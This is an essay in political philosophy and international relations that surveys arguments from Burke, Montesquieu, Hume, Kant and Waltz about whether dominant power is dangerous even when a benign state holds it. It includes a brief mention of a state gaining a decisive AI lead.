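# Whether unbalanced power is dangerous even when held by a benign state

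## What counts as unbalanced power, and what counts as a benign state

Unbalanced power is power that no other state or likely coalition of states can offset. Political philosophers and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether such power is dangerous in itself or only when a bad government holds it. The hard case is a benign state with unbalanced power. Such a state has an elected legislature, working courts and no declared wish to conquer anyone, but nobody else could resist it if its aims changed.

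In 1793 Edmund Burke, a member of the British House of Commons, feared the power of his own country. Britain was at war with revolutionary France, alongside Austria, Prussia and Spain. Burke loathed the revolution and wanted it crushed. But in a memorandum on allied policy, printed in volume four of *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*, he objected to a plan that would leave France with no colonies, commerce or navy. Britain, he pointed out, already had nearly all the world's trade and an empire in India. "I dread our own power and our own ambition," he wrote. If Britain could one day permit or forbid every other nation's trade, the British might promise not to abuse that power, but Burke argued that other nations would expect them to. He thought it certain that those nations would sooner or later combine against Britain, perhaps to its ruin.

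That passage expresses two worries. Britain might misuse its power, since the British were men and men like to aggrandize themselves, and it might suffer merely for having that power, however well it behaved.

### Anarchy, balance and the strongest state

Both worries arise because states have no government over them. Scholars call this condition anarchy, but the term does not imply chaos, since states trade, sign treaties and obey most international law most of the time. They have no higher authority to call on, however, when a stronger state attacks. Mearsheimer (2025), a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in *War and International Politics* that war is therefore always possible and states must prepare for it even in peacetime. He belongs to the school of structural realism (also called neorealism), which explains the behaviour of states chiefly by the distribution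 of power among them.

Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, uses a loose working definition in its explainer *Grand Strategy* (2024), where a great power is a state in the top rank of military strength. The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke set a much harder test, requiring a great power to be able to hold out against all the others even if they united.

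"Balance of power" can loosely mean whatever distribution of capabilities exists, so people who favour American dominance can call American superiority a "favorable" balance. The stricter and more useful meaning is a distribution in which no state can overpower the rest.

States balance when they act to reach or restore such a distribution. They can arm themselves, which is internal balancing, or find allies, which is external balancing. Balancing in the Cold War was mostly internal. The Soviet Union could put more troops into Europe, so the United States built up its technology, above all nuclear weapons, and no third state was strong enough to shift the balance by changing sides. The coalitions that beat Napoleon are the standard example of external balancing. The term "outside check" is broader and covers any restraint on a state that comes from the power of other states, including the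 mere knowledge that they could arm or ally if provoked. Domestic checks are the restraints a government meets at home, from its constitution, courts, legislature, elections, press and officials.

Political scientists use the term unipolarity when one state is far ahead of the others, as the United States was after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and that also excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and competent institutions. A unipolar system has only one such state. By their figures, in 2006 the United States produced 46 percent of the combined economic output of seven major powers and accounted for about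 66 percent of their military spending. That spending was around 4 percent of US output, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent in the peak years of the Cold War.

These numbers describe only resources. Ikenberry and colleagues use "unipolarity" for the distribution of capabilities, and they treat hegemony and empire as political relationships that such a distribution may or may not produce. In *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, Nexon and Wright (2007) describe an empire as a core state ruling its peripheries through local intermediaries. The core can play the peripheries off against one another, so divide and rule replaces the balance of power.

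Writers use "hegemony" for everything from polite leadership to near-total control. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article on war in unipolar systems, clearly distinguishes it from unipolarity. A unipolar system is still anarchic because the strongest state's preponderance is incomplete. Other states keep a good deal of freedom and may go their own way on matters they care about more than it does. If the strongest state becomes able to control the external behaviour of all the others, it is a hegemon and the system is a hierarchy. Monteiro writes that his theory no longer applies at that point. This is because theories of unipolarity are about whether weaker states choose to arm, resist, ally or go along, and under a hegemon in this sense they no longer have that choice.

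In Monteiro's account, the United States after 1991 stayed well short of that line. He separates minor powers, which could not deter it, from major powers, which could not match its global reach but had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He counted every other nuclear-armed state as a major power, including China, Russia and North Korea. American power was therefore unbalanced in the sense that no state could rival it across the world, but eight states could still make it very dangerous to attack them. Earlier leading powers had even less of an advantage. Napoleon's France could not match the Royal Navy, and the United States of 1945 to 1949 faced a Soviet army that was stronger on land in Europe and Asia.

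Unbalanced power comes in degrees, and almost all observed cases are of the milder kind, which seriously limits how far the evidence applies to more extreme ones. A finding about how states behaved toward Washington in 1999 may not hold for a state so powerful that others could not defend even their own territory against it.

Scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. Mearsheimer dates the end of unipolarity to about 2017, by which time, in his view, China and Russia had become great powers again. Stephen Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, replies that the United States has slipped but is still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else, and that the best sign of this is how little balancing there is. The title of Toft's article, *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, suggests another possibility, a shift to two leading powers. Much of the disagreement is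 about where to set the threshold for unipolarity.

### What makes a state benign

People who call a state benign may mean what its leaders want, how it is governed, or how it has behaved so far. These often go together, but not always. Victorian Britain, for example, was liberal by the standards of its day but kept annexing territory.

A state is benign in its motives if the people who run it mean no harm to others. Structural realists can accept that such states exist. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), credits the United States with benign intent in the same passage in which he calls unbalanced power a potential danger whoever wields it. But motives can change quickly. In 1945, as Mearsheimer recalls, the United States was allied with China against Japan and with the Soviet Union against Germany. Within about five years, Japan and West Germany were on its side, and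 China and the Soviet Union were its adversaries. In China's case, a new government had taken over in 1949, rather than the same leaders changing their minds. A state deciding how far to trust a much stronger one has to worry about both possibilities.

Institutions look like a better basis for calling a state benign because they outlast leaders. In this sense, a state is benign if its domestic checks reliably stop its government from doing serious harm. But legislatures can give up their powers, courts can become unwilling to use theirs, and dominance may contribute to both. Ikenberry and colleagues suggest that primacy could profoundly change the dominant state's domestic politics and institutions. They report the conventional view that the Soviet threat made American interest groups and the public defer to the government on foreign policy, and made the government cautious because a mistake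 could be fatal. With the threat gone, interest groups may capture parts of foreign policy for their own purposes, or leaders may use their new freedom to take risks and persuade the public to accept them. Anyone who relies on institutions to restrain a dominant state therefore has to show that those institutions would still work once the state is dominant.

Past conduct is the easiest of these to observe. If a state has been strong for decades and has mostly left others alone, that is evidence of something, but what it shows depends on the conditions the state faced at the time. According to Waltz, American allies could count on protection for almost half a century because protecting them seemed to serve American security against a constant Soviet threat. Once that threat went away, he argues, American policy was free to become capricious. One can doubt that it became as capricious as he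 says and still accept the general point that a state's good behaviour in front of a powerful rival is weak evidence of how it will behave without one.

Robert Jervis, in his chapter of Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity* (2012), covers two of these senses when he writes that, on realist assumptions, the sole great power will probably be hard to restrain "no matter how benign its intentions or domestic regime". Defenders of a dominant democracy seldom need to dispute the claim about intentions, because their case rests on whether the domestic regime can restrain the state when other states cannot.

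### Dangerous to whom

"Dangerous" is as ambiguous as "benign", because it can refer to any of three harms, each of which can happen without the others. A state with unbalanced power might harm other states. It might ruin itself, by taking on more than it can sustain or by frightening others into a coalition against it. Or its own citizens might lose their liberty.

In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain forced China, the weaker side, to cede Hong Kong, open ports to British trade and pay an indemnity. No coalition came to China's aid, and Britain's Parliament lost none of its powers.

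Burke's prediction describes how a state could be ruined without harming others. His imagined Britain could keep its promise, never interfere with foreign cargo, and still face a hostile alliance, because other nations would be reacting to what it could do. A state can also exhaust itself by guaranteeing the safety of more allies than it can afford to defend, and those allies would have no complaint until the money ran out.

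Loss of liberty could occur on its own in a dominant state that leaves its neighbours in peace and lives within its means. Its government could build surveillance and security forces against foreign enemies and then turn them on the opposition at home, and foreigners might notice nothing.

Distinguishing these dangers matters because evidence about one is often poor evidence about another, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. Cutting commitments abroad may save a state from exhaustion but do nothing for its dissidents. A strong rival may protect third countries from the dominant state but also give that state's government a lasting excuse for emergency powers.

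### The evidence and its limits

Much of the debate consists of arguments from general premises about human ambition, law or the effects of anarchy. Some of these arguments are very good, but they depend on premises that the two sides tend to dispute. For example, someone who thinks regimes differ deeply in how they use power will not accept a proof that starts by treating all states alike.

Case studies can test the premises against history, but there are few cases of the right kind. The usual list of bids for dominance in modern Europe includes those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, all defeated by coalitions. Few people would call any of these states benign, though Germany in 1914 had an elected parliament. Their neighbours may have been responding to aggression as much as to strength, in which case we can learn little from the list about a powerful state that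 isn't aggressive.

The one clear case of unipolarity has the opposite problem. The United States was a democracy throughout, so there is no unipolar autocracy to compare it with. Jervis expects that the system would have worked very differently under Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, but this is a thought experiment. He also says that scholars have neither a powerful theory of unipolar systems nor much evidence about them. Monteiro presents his own examples as illustrations rather than a test, partly because the period was too short and partly because the United States pursued dominance throughout, so he could not observe what happens when the strongest state steps back.

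Counts of wars, alliances and conquests cover more cases, but researchers have no agreed unit for measuring power. One widely used index combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population, and a researcher who chooses other components may get a different list of dominant states. Monteiro counts thirteen years at war out of twenty-two for the United States after the Cold War, but these years all describe one country and so amount to a single case.

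The last kind of evidence concerns a decisive AI lead, which no state has yet. This is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that rivals could no longer defend themselves against the state that holds it. It is a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination".

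No state has held such a lead, so analysts have to reason from lesser kinds of superiority, which are an uncertain guide. Mateusz, who quotes Bostrom's definition in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns against assuming that a much stronger state can impose its will, and points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq supports this warning less clearly than the essay suggests, because the United States did remove the Iraqi government, as it intended. But American superiority was not enough to determine what replaced it.

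## Enlightenment arguments against universal monarchy and a world state

Burke came late to an argument that Europeans had been having since the 1520s about what they called universal monarchy. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, quotes the historian Franz Bosbach, who defines it as a supreme power in Europe that had, or presumed to have, the right to regulate and coerce every other state. Despite the name, a republic could hold such power, and it did not have to rule the whole world. Universal monarchy also goes further than hegemony in Monteiro's sense, since it covers what other states do at home.

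Charles V gave people good reason to fear a universal monarchy. He inherited Spain, the Netherlands, southern Italy, the Austrian lands and a growing empire in America, and was elected Holy Roman Emperor. In 1525 his army captured the king of France. From the 1660s people suspected Louis XIV of France of seeking universal monarchy. This suspicion peaked in 1700, when the last Habsburg king of Spain left his whole empire to Louis's grandson.

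### Why nobody could stay on top

The French political philosopher Montesquieu, in *Reflections on Universal Monarchy in Europe* (1734), asked whether any European nation could still gain a lasting superiority over the others, as Rome had. He thought this had become all but impossible. (He also thought better of publishing, because the essay was rude about France and he feared the censors. It first appeared in 1891.)

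One reason was that conquest was no longer profitable. Roman generals sacked cities, sold the land and the inhabitants, and carried the proceeds home. A modern king had to maintain any fortress he captured, and he supported his army by spending his own treasure in the enemy's country, which enriched the people he was trying to conquer. A state also could not keep an advantage to itself for long. If one army learned a better way to conduct a siege, the others soon learned it too, and when Louis XIV borrowed from his subjects, the English and the Dutch borrowed from theirs. Power now depended on wealth, which moved between countries. Gold flowing into a rich country raised its prices and its artisans' wages until foreigners could undersell it.

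Montesquieu's main example was Spain. He supposed that mining and shipping precious metal at first cost one sixty-fourth of the metal's value. Each time the quantity of silver in Europe doubled, the same cargo bought half as much, so the cost rose to two sixty-fourths of its value, then four, and so on. He reckoned that silver had already doubled five times, which put the cost at half the cargo's value. One more doubling would eliminate the profit. Meanwhile, Spain had neglected its farms and workshops. Charles's son Philip II, who had more silver than any king before him, declared himself bankrupt.

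Montesquieu thought that fear, rather than reasoning, had led Louis XIV's enemies to accuse him of seeking universal monarchy. He argued that even if Louis had won the battle of Blenheim in 1704, the conquest of Europe would barely have begun. Louis would have had to stretch his forces further, the neutral states would have taken sides, and his allies might have reconsidered.

Napoleon tested Montesquieu's argument about seventy years later. By 1810 he controlled most of Europe west of Russia, directly or through relatives and clients, and he made the conquered pay for his armies, so Montesquieu was wrong about the profits of war. But Montesquieu had only ruled out a lasting superiority, and Napoleon's lasted less than a decade. His enemies, especially the Prussians, copied his methods and then combined against him. Whether superiority lasts therefore depends largely on how quickly rivals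 can copy it. Outside Europe they often could not copy fast enough, and Spain's conquests in Mexico and Peru were already two centuries old when Montesquieu wrote.

### Size, despotism and collapse

Montesquieu made a separate argument about liberty inside a large state. He wrote that a great empire needs a despot. Orders take a long time to travel, so the ruler must make up for the delay by deciding quickly. A distant governor will neglect his duties unless he is afraid. A larger state faces more unexpected events, so its law must come from one person who can change it constantly. Without such authority, the provinces break away and live under their own laws.

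Montesquieu supported this by contrasting free Europe with servile Asia, a difference he attributed to plains, rivers and mountains. This is the worst part of the essay, and it includes the claim that the histories of Asia do not record a single action by a free soul. One of his footnotes is more useful because it addresses a difficult case, Spain's rule over Flanders and parts of Italy, which had kept their own laws for generations. He answered that Spain had compensated them with immense sums of money, so an empire could apparently do without despotism for as long as it could pay for loyalty.

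The Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), explained how such empires destroy themselves. A warlike nobility builds the monarchy. Once the monarchy has grown, its wars take place far from the capital and matter to only a small part of the state, so the military spirit fades at the centre. The nobles are loyal to the king, but they prefer to live at court and refuse commands on remote frontiers. The king has to hire foreigners instead, who have no attachment to him and sooner or later turn on him or join any rebel who offers pay and plunder. Hume pictured this happening to the Bourbons, the French royal house, whose nobles would fight bravely for glory but never agree to "languish in the garrisons of Hungary or Lithuania".

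Hume thought a universal monarchy could never last long. Rome is a problem for this claim, since its western empire survived for about five hundred years after Augustus. The English historian Gibbon, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, gave a similar account of legions picking up the vices of mercenaries in distant wars, and he blamed Rome's decline on "immoderate greatness". But he found it more surprising that the empire had lasted so long than that it fell. In his account, the legions first destroyed the freedom of the republic and only later the authority of the emperors. Romans lost their liberty centuries before the empire fell, so its collapse did not protect them.

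### Whether to fear a just state

Hume thought that a leading state would make enemies however moderately it used its authority. He attributed this to the same principle, "call it envy or prudence", that led the Athenians to banish citizens who became too prominent. He acknowledged that Rome was a major exception. It was not moderate at all, yet no general coalition ever formed against it, and several neighbouring kings helped it conquer the others. Hume could name only one ruler in Roman history who seemed to understand the danger, Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage so that Rome would still have a rival.

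In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Vattel argued that a state's growing power does not by itself give its neighbours the right to attack it. A state is a threat only if it also has the will to do harm, though he regretted that one can almost always presume the will where a state could oppress others with impunity. He wrote that the right to act in advance is proportional to the probability of the danger multiplied by the size of the evil. If the evil is the loss of a country's independence, even a modest probability justifies a great deal of precaution, but Vattel still wanted some sign of ambition or injustice before anyone used force.

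Even without such a sign, Vattel thought other states should not simply do nothing. They may form alliances and give one another trading privileges that they deny to the powerful state. Neither measure injures that state, since everyone is free to choose friends and grant favours. This seems a sensible and fairly mild rule for dealing with a benign state. The balance of power was not his main concern, however. It hardly figures in *The Law of Nations*, a long book, according to *Vattel, the Balance of Power, and the Moral Justification of War*.

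Vattel thought one formidable state, England, threatened nobody's liberty. It held the balance between France and Austria and seemed "cured of the rage for conquest". But Britain was expanding overseas when he wrote. In 1757 the East India Company won the battle of Plassey, which opened the way to British rule in Bengal, and in 1759 a British army took Quebec. England may well have looked harmless to Vattel because he was judging it by its conduct in Europe, where it had strong rivals.

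Hume was less impressed with Britain as a guardian of the balance, and his criticism shows how a state can ruin itself by checking another's power. He approved of the policy but thought the British pursued it with far too much passion. He argued that they could have had the peace of 1697 in 1692, that of 1712 in 1708 and that of 1748 in 1743. He blamed British vehemence more than French ambition for over half of the wars with France and for all of the public debt. In his view, Britain's allies had learned to count on its forces as their own, so they refused reasonable terms and kept fighting at British expense. He also feared that the British would eventually tire of these wars and stop caring about Europe, as the Athenians had given up on foreign affairs.

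Burke worried about what would happen if Britain succeeded. In the same memorandum of 1793 he argued that Europe could not keep its liberties unless France remained "a very great and preponderating power", even though he considered its current rulers a gang of robbers and murderers. If the allies took away its frontier, either France would fight to recover it, perhaps for a century, or its neighbours would start carving France up as they were already carving up Poland. Prussia would want compensation for whatever Austria gained. A coalition that forms to stop one dominant state may allow another to emerge if it wins too completely. The victors of 1815 more or less followed this advice and left France a great power.

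### Refuge and rivalry

Gibbon thought that having many states kept any one of them from conquering the rest and also protected people from their own rulers. In an earlier chapter, *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, he imagined a modern tyrant who met no resistance from his conscience or his people. The tyrant would still have to consider the example of other kings, the opinion of the day, the advice of his allies and the threat from his enemies. His victims could escape over the border, make a new career and complain in safety. The enemies of a Roman emperor could not, because the empire filled the known world and had become "a safe and dreary prison".

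Gibbon writes that beyond the Roman frontier lay deserts, hostile tribes and "dependent kings", who would gladly hand over a fugitive in return for the emperor's protection. These kings show that a dominant state can deny its dissidents refuge abroad without conquering its neighbours, as long as it makes them want its favour more than they want to shelter the dissidents.

Gibbon also argued that Europe had more chances of good government because it was divided into independent states. He counted twelve kingdoms and three notable republics, and reasoned that if fools ruled some of them, someone capable was probably ruling another. In the Roman Empire, the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on one or two rulers, who might be children. He thought competition among the European states sped up the growth of knowledge and industry, and that their wars kept their armies in practice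 while settling very little. He was writing before the French Revolution, and his description of the wars no longer fit after 1792.

### What Kant rejected

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant took up both the argument from size and the argument from rivalry. In "Theory and Practice" (1793), he says that constant war must eventually drive states, even against their will, into a common constitution, much as violence drives individuals to form a state. He adds that such a peace might be even more dangerous to freedom, because it could lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened in some states that grew too large. In that case, war must instead drive states into a federation under agreed law, without a single head.

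In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant compares a world of separate states, which tends toward war, with one in which a single power outgrows the others and becomes a universal monarchy. He prefers the separate states because laws lose their vigour as the range of government expands, and because a "soulless despotism", after destroying the seed of good, finally decays into anarchy.

The first claim is about administration, and the second is about how despotism ends. The first does not by itself lead to despotism, since a government whose laws barely reach the provinces might leave them alone. Montesquieu supplies the missing step by arguing that distant governors obey only out of fear. The second claim matters because peace is the main benefit a universal monarchy offers, and if Kant is right, that peace would not last. But he does not explain in the passage why a despotism would collapse,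 and the two claims are in some tension. A government that could enforce its laws everywhere would have one less reason to rule by fear, but if it were despotic anyway, it would also have removed one of the most likely causes of its collapse.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant opposed every world state or only one created by force. Kleingeld argues for the narrower reading in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004). Kant says elsewhere that reason requires states to join a world republic, and he accepts a voluntary league as a substitute because states do not want to join. She argues that he uses "universal monarchy" to mean an empire in which one state absorbs the rest. Kant also thought that even a bad government improves the position of individuals without a state, because they have no legal order to lose. Citizens of existing states do have one, and a conqueror would override their self-government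 and might abolish rights they already have. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein similarly reads Kant's remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

Fang replies that Kant knew that most states began in violence but did not think this made them despotic forever. The danger must therefore lie in how a world state would work once it existed, even if it were republican and founded by consent.

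Each side can cite a passage from Kant. The phrase "one power overgrowing the rest" in the 1795 text sounds like conquest, as Kleingeld says. The 1793 text fits Fang's reading better, because there war wears the states down until they accept a common constitution without a conqueror, and this might lead to despotism. Kant may have held both views, or he may have changed his emphasis between the two essays.

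The dispute matters a good deal for the design of a world federation, but less for the case of a benign state that simply dominates the others. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant forbids compulsion even when it is well meant. People under a tyrant may want to be rid of him without wanting to join their liberator's federation on the liberator's terms. She names revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as strong states that tried and failed to impose their own versions of republicanism or democracy on others.

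### Distance, rivals and exits

The arguments that depend on distance are weaker now. Montesquieu's Persia needed several months to assemble its troops, but railways, telegraphs and aircraft have ended such delays. Large free countries also exist now. The United States covers much of a continent and India has more than 1.4 billion people, and both have held competitive elections and kept their provinces without ruling their governors by fear. (The American Federalists had already argued that a federal constitution could make size safe.) Hume's argument is only partly about distance, because a government that can fly soldiers to the frontier in a day still has to find people willing to serve there in a war that hardly concerns them.

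Fang accepts that technology can solve the problem of governing at a distance, but doubts that it can make citizens care. In Fang's reading of Kant, public argument about politics is the main protection against despotism, and the business of a world government would be too remote and abstract to keep people arguing.

Rulers also have more reason than ordinary people to adopt new technology, and more money to spend on it. Fang cites a review of research that found people participate less in larger municipalities. That is weak evidence for a claim about the whole world. In most democracies, more people vote in national elections than in local ones, although national government is further away.

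The arguments about rivals and exits do not depend on slow communication. Kant wrote in 1786 that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism. He reasoned that a state needs wealth to be strong and that people will not produce wealth without some freedom, so a king who fears his neighbours has to allow his subjects some liberty. A world state would have no neighbours to fear. Modern communication does not restore that pressure, and it makes a fugitive like the one Gibbon described easier to find.

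Rivalry does not reliably produce freedom, however, because fear of other states can also lead a government to restrict it. Eighteenth-century Prussia had dangerous neighbours on several sides, and its kings responded by building a huge army and ruling without a national parliament. Frederick the Great did allow a fair amount of religious and philosophical argument, so the example does not count entirely against Kant. But Kant also believed, as Kleingeld explains, that war and the threat of it curtail citizens' freedom and use up money that could go to their education.

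If the stronger arguments against universal monarchy are that it would have no rivals and that its subjects would have nowhere to flee, physical size matters less than these writers supposed. A small country that no coalition could resist would also have no rival to fear, and it could frighten its neighbours into returning its exiles.

### The case for a single government

One drawback of having many states is that they arm against one another, which Montesquieu called a disease. As soon as one king enlarged his army, the others enlarged theirs, and the only result was "the common ruin". He conceded in a footnote that this exhausting effort was the main thing that maintained the balance.

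The Italian poet Dante Alighieri argued in *De Monarchia*, in the early fourteenth century, that the world needed one monarch. He reasoned that when two princes quarrel and neither is subject to the other, they need a third to judge between them. If that judge has an equal, those two may also quarrel, so there must finally be a judge who has no equal. Dante also thought that greed was the chief enemy of justice, and that a ruler whose lands stopped only at the ocean would have nothing left to covet. His monarch would settle matters common to all mankind and leave each people its own laws.

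The argument about the judge is a good one, and Kant accepted much of it. In 1800 the Prussian political writer Friedrich Gentz used it against voluntary leagues. He argued that a treaty among free states lasts only while no member has both the will and the power to break it, and that under those conditions there would be peace even without the treaty. Kleingeld answers that a league can still provide mediators who prevent or shorten some wars. That seems right, but mediators do not help much against a state strong enough to ignore them.

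More recent defenders of world government have proposed stronger remedies. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted to turn the United Nations into a cosmopolitan democracy with greater powers of coercion. The philosopher Thomas Carson argued that the great powers could agree to form a world state and compel all other countries to join. Carson's plan would solve the problem of enforcement by creating a power that no one could resist, which is what Vattel relied on neighbouring states to prevent. Nuclear weapons have made the case for such plans more serious than it was in the eighteenth century, when Gibbon called Europe's wars "temperate".

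Dante's claim about greed is much weaker, because rulers can want things other than land. Rome is the nearest test. Gibbon thought the human race had never been happier than between the death of Domitian in 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180, when a series of good emperors held absolute power. Marcus Aurelius, the last of them, hated war and wanted to pardon a man who had rebelled against him. But the senate and the laws could not correct an emperor's vices, and when Marcus died, his son Commodus inherited the same powers and abused them. Rome by then had neither effective domestic checks nor a rival that could shelter an emperor's enemies, so we can't tell from its history which would have protected the Romans better.

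## The structural realist argument that unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, reached a conclusion close to Burke's, but his argument doesn't depend on ambition or greed. He argued that a state can be dangerous to its neighbours even when decent, well-meaning people run it, because the neighbours have to worry about what it could do later and have nobody to appeal to if it harms them.

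Waltz developed this argument over about a decade. In *America as a Model for the World?* (1991), he compared the two Cold War superpowers and found that they behaved alike because they were in similar positions. In the early 1960s the United States carried out the largest peacetime military build-up to that point, even though it was already well ahead in strategic weapons and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was trying to cut his conventional forces. The Soviet Union soon followed the American example. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz observed that no country held the United States in check any longer, and he expected other powers, alone or together, to bring American power back into balance. His 2000 article gives the fullest version of the argument.

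### The steps of the argument

Waltz did not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. States have no government above them, so a state cannot count on anyone to enforce another state's promises.
2. A state whose power nobody can offset is able to harm others at little risk to itself.
3. Good intentions do not remove this danger. The state may change its mind, and it also decides for itself what peace and justice require, which others may see differently.
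4. A good form of government does not remove it either, because a state's position shapes its conduct more than its regime does.
5. Therefore unbalanced power is a potential danger to others, whoever holds it.
6. States want to survive, so some of those that can will arm or ally against such a power, even if it behaves with restraint.
7. Dominant powers also take on too many tasks abroad and weaken themselves.
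8. Therefore unbalanced power is unlikely to last.

The argument has two conclusions. Step 5 is about harm to other states, and step 8 is about what happens to the dominant state. The argument does not address the liberty of the dominant state's own citizens.

"Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," Waltz writes. The French archbishop Fénelon, who tutored a grandson of Louis XIV, had made a stronger claim. According to *IR Folks from Times Past* (2013), he thought that a prince able to overawe all the others would inevitably abuse his power, barring a miracle. One well-behaved dominant state would refute Fénelon's claim, unless it counted as the miracle, but it would not refute Waltz, who claims only that the danger is potential.

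Such a modest claim gives little guidance. Almost anything could be dangerous, and a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Step 4 is meant to show that the danger is more than a bare possibility, and critics are most likely to reject this step. Waltz's comparison of the superpowers covers weapons and interventions abroad, where they had a lot in common, but they were less alike in how they treated their allies. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep them obedient. The United States withdrew its troops from France when France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to leave. Waltz also rejected the theory that democracies are peaceful toward one another, which bears on whether domestic institutions can restrain a state as rivals would.

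### Too many tasks

Waltz gives two reasons for thinking that unbalanced power does not last. The first (step 7), which would apply even if no other state reacted, is that a large state has interests in many places and therefore tends to take on tasks for the whole international system. Jervis similarly holds that a state's interests expand with its power.

Waltz thinks the lack of serious threats makes this worse because it lets policy become capricious. He quotes Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, who joked in 1991 that he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung".

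Waltz gives Bosnia as his example and writes that "one example is enough to show this." The United States failed to respond to genocidal war there until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. It then acted to preserve its leadership in Europe, according to Waltz, rather than for its own security. A single example is not really enough, and in this one a dominant power did too little for several years, which is hard to describe as taking on too many tasks. The case does show that people who depend on a dominant state may have to wait for help until its elections give its leaders a reason to act.

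Some of Waltz's other examples count against the link between threats and steadiness. He says American conduct in Central America over the past century gives little evidence of self-restraint in the absence of countervailing power. He also mentions that the United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week and undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile. Both interventions took place during the Cold War, when the United States had a formidable rival. But the Soviet Union was far away and did little to protect small countries in the Western Hemisphere, and American fear of communism was one of the reasons for intervening. An outside check apparently has to be strong in the region where a state might intervene.

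Waltz's statistical support for the claim about overreach is even weaker. He reports that Ted Robert Gurr examined 336 polities and concluded, as Robert Wesson had before him, that imperial decay comes mainly from the misuse of power, "which follows inevitably from its concentration". A reader would naturally assume that Gurr found this pattern in those cases.

Gurr (1974), in *Persistence and Change in Political Systems, 1800–1971*, did study 336 political systems, in 91 countries. But he was testing whether a government's internal features, such as how democratic or how complex it was, explained how long it lasted. He was not testing the effects of dominance abroad, and most of his countries never had any. One of his main findings fits badly with the quotation. Consistently autocratic systems, like consistently democratic ones, tended to outlast mixed ones. If concentrating power were enough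 to cause decay, autocracies should have been short-lived. (A regime can survive while its empire shrinks, so the finding does not refute Waltz either.)

The quoted sentence comes from the preface to Wesson's *The Imperial Order* (1967), and Waltz notes in a footnote that he took it from Gurr's article. Wesson compared centralized empires such as Rome and imperial China with systems of competing states, and argued that unchecked rulers become oppressive and their societies stagnate. His argument is much closer to Gibbon than to a theory of foreign commitments. It might apply to a dominant republic if dominance abroad concentrated power at home, but Waltz does not argue that it does.

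Recent history offers somewhat better evidence. Stephen Walt, another realist, wrote in a 2016 discussion for H-Diplo/ISSF that American hubris since the early 1990s had led to a series of debacles, most notably in Iraq. The United States did not have to invade Iraq. The invasion was also very expensive, but it did not by itself end American primacy.

### The comparison with a constitution

Waltz's second reason is that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it now acts with "moderation, restraint, and forbearance". He supports this with the American founders' warnings against power without checks and balances, and asks whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous between states than within one.

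The comparison seems fair as far as the danger goes, and if anything it understates the problem. Foreigners who dislike what a government does usually can't vote against it or sue it, as its own citizens can.

The remedies are very different, though. Congress can refuse a president money and a court can strike down an order, usually without violence. States check one another with armies and alliances, which are expensive even in peacetime and sometimes fail. The founders did not want to protect liberty in that way. In the sixth of the *Federalist Papers*, which Waltz cites, Alexander Hamilton tried to persuade thirteen American states to accept a common government by listing the many wars that republics had fought. The founders made that government stronger than any state and tried to make it safe by dividing its powers. A defender of American dominance can therefore appeal to the same founders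 and say that the United States has had the necessary checks since 1789. Waltz would have to answer that foreigners can only be lucky to benefit from those checks, because Americans elect the people who operate them.

The founders also based their warning on human nature, which Waltz's theory is supposed to do without. But Waltz doesn't need to show that power corrupts, only that nobody can be sure it won't.

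### Promises that successors need not keep

The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of why this uncertainty is so hard to remove in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which describes a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer an agreement to a fight, but fail to agree because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break the deal, even if neither is lying now. Fearon applied this mainly to rising powers, which cannot credibly promise to be moderate once they are stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

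A benign state that is already dominant has a similar difficulty, because its leaders cannot make promises for their successors. In 1972 Richard Nixon signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from it, as its terms allowed. Jervis made the general point in 1978 when he wrote that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power", a passage Christopher Layne quotes in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006). Layne is a structural realist who, like Waltz, predicted in 1993 that other great powers would soon rise to offset the United States.

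Sometimes a dominant state does not even want to bind itself. Layne cites a 1957 message in which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the West German chancellor that Washington could not accept a formula for prior consultation that would limit its freedom to act. West Germany was a close ally, and the American government wished it well. A dominant state could make its promises more believable by disarming or by helping others to arm, but either step would reduce the imbalance of power.

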